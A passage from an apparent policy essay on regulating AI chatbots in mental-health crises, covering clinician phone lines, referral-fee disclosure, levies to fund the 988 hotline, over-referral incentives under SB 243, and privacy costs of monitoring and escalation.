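Patients most need a way around the software at a clinic or health plan, where a wrong answer can determine whether they get an appointment. Every screen could show a phone number for reaching a clinician. If 1,000 people a week called for 12 or 13 minutes each, about the length of Kaiser's former triage calls according to the union, the plan would need roughly six full-time clinicians. No trial seems to have measured how many triage errors this would prevent. People who are confident on the phone might also use the line more than people who are severely depressed.

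### Following the money

Disclosure of payments is meant to discourage assistants from steering users toward therapists whose bookings earn a fee. Printing "we earn a fee if you book this therapist" beside a name is easy, but the economic models of commissions suggest that telling users doesn't always help. Giving a regulator the full list of payments to compare with the assistant's recommendations would probably do more good.

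Companies could also help pay for the services they send people to. The earlier estimate was that if 5% of at-risk American ChatGPT users acted on a referral, 988 would receive another 58,500 contacts a month. Assuming a counsellor's time costs $50 an hour, those conversations would cost about $8 million a year if everyone called, or $31 million if everyone texted. The real cost could be higher, because counsellors are also paid while they wait for calls, or lower, because some handle several text conversations at once. Google has promised $30 million over three years for hotlines around the world, which is useful but modest compared with these costs.

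Charging companies for each referral would give them a reason to refer fewer people. A levy based on their number of users, like the telephone fees that fund 988 in some states, would avoid this problem. A public levy would also protect crisis lines better than donations, because a donor can stop giving at any time and a charity that depends on OpenAI's money may hesitate to criticise ChatGPT.

### Would mandates make assistants refer everyone?

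SB 243 penalises an operator for a missing referral but not for an unnecessary one, which adds to companies' existing incentive to refer too readily. If a crisis banner appeared at the slightest sign of sadness, users might learn to ignore it, even in a real crisis.

One answer is to protect a company from liability for a single miss if outside audits show that it keeps both kinds of error below published limits. A family that lost someone to an obvious failure might reasonably object, so the protection shouldn't cover recklessness or a known fault that the company didn't fix. Strict audit rules could also favour the largest companies. When California considered another chatbot bill in 2026, one industry group argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California State Assembly.

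Monitoring is the harder objection, because better detection requires companies to examine more of what people write. The judges in *Nally* feared that people would stop confiding in counsellors, and the same could happen with chatbots, which many people choose because no human is listening. There is little direct evidence on how many would write less if they knew they were being monitored. SB 243 at least bars operators from including personal information in their reports.

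The remedies also differ a good deal in how much privacy Dana loses. Software that shows her a phone number doesn't have to tell anyone what she wrote. Having a human reviewer read her chat is more intrusive, and calling the police is more intrusive still, since it could bring officers to her door over an ambiguous sentence. A company could limit the damage by explaining before any crisis what would lead to each step, and by asking Dana's permission unless there is an immediate danger to life.
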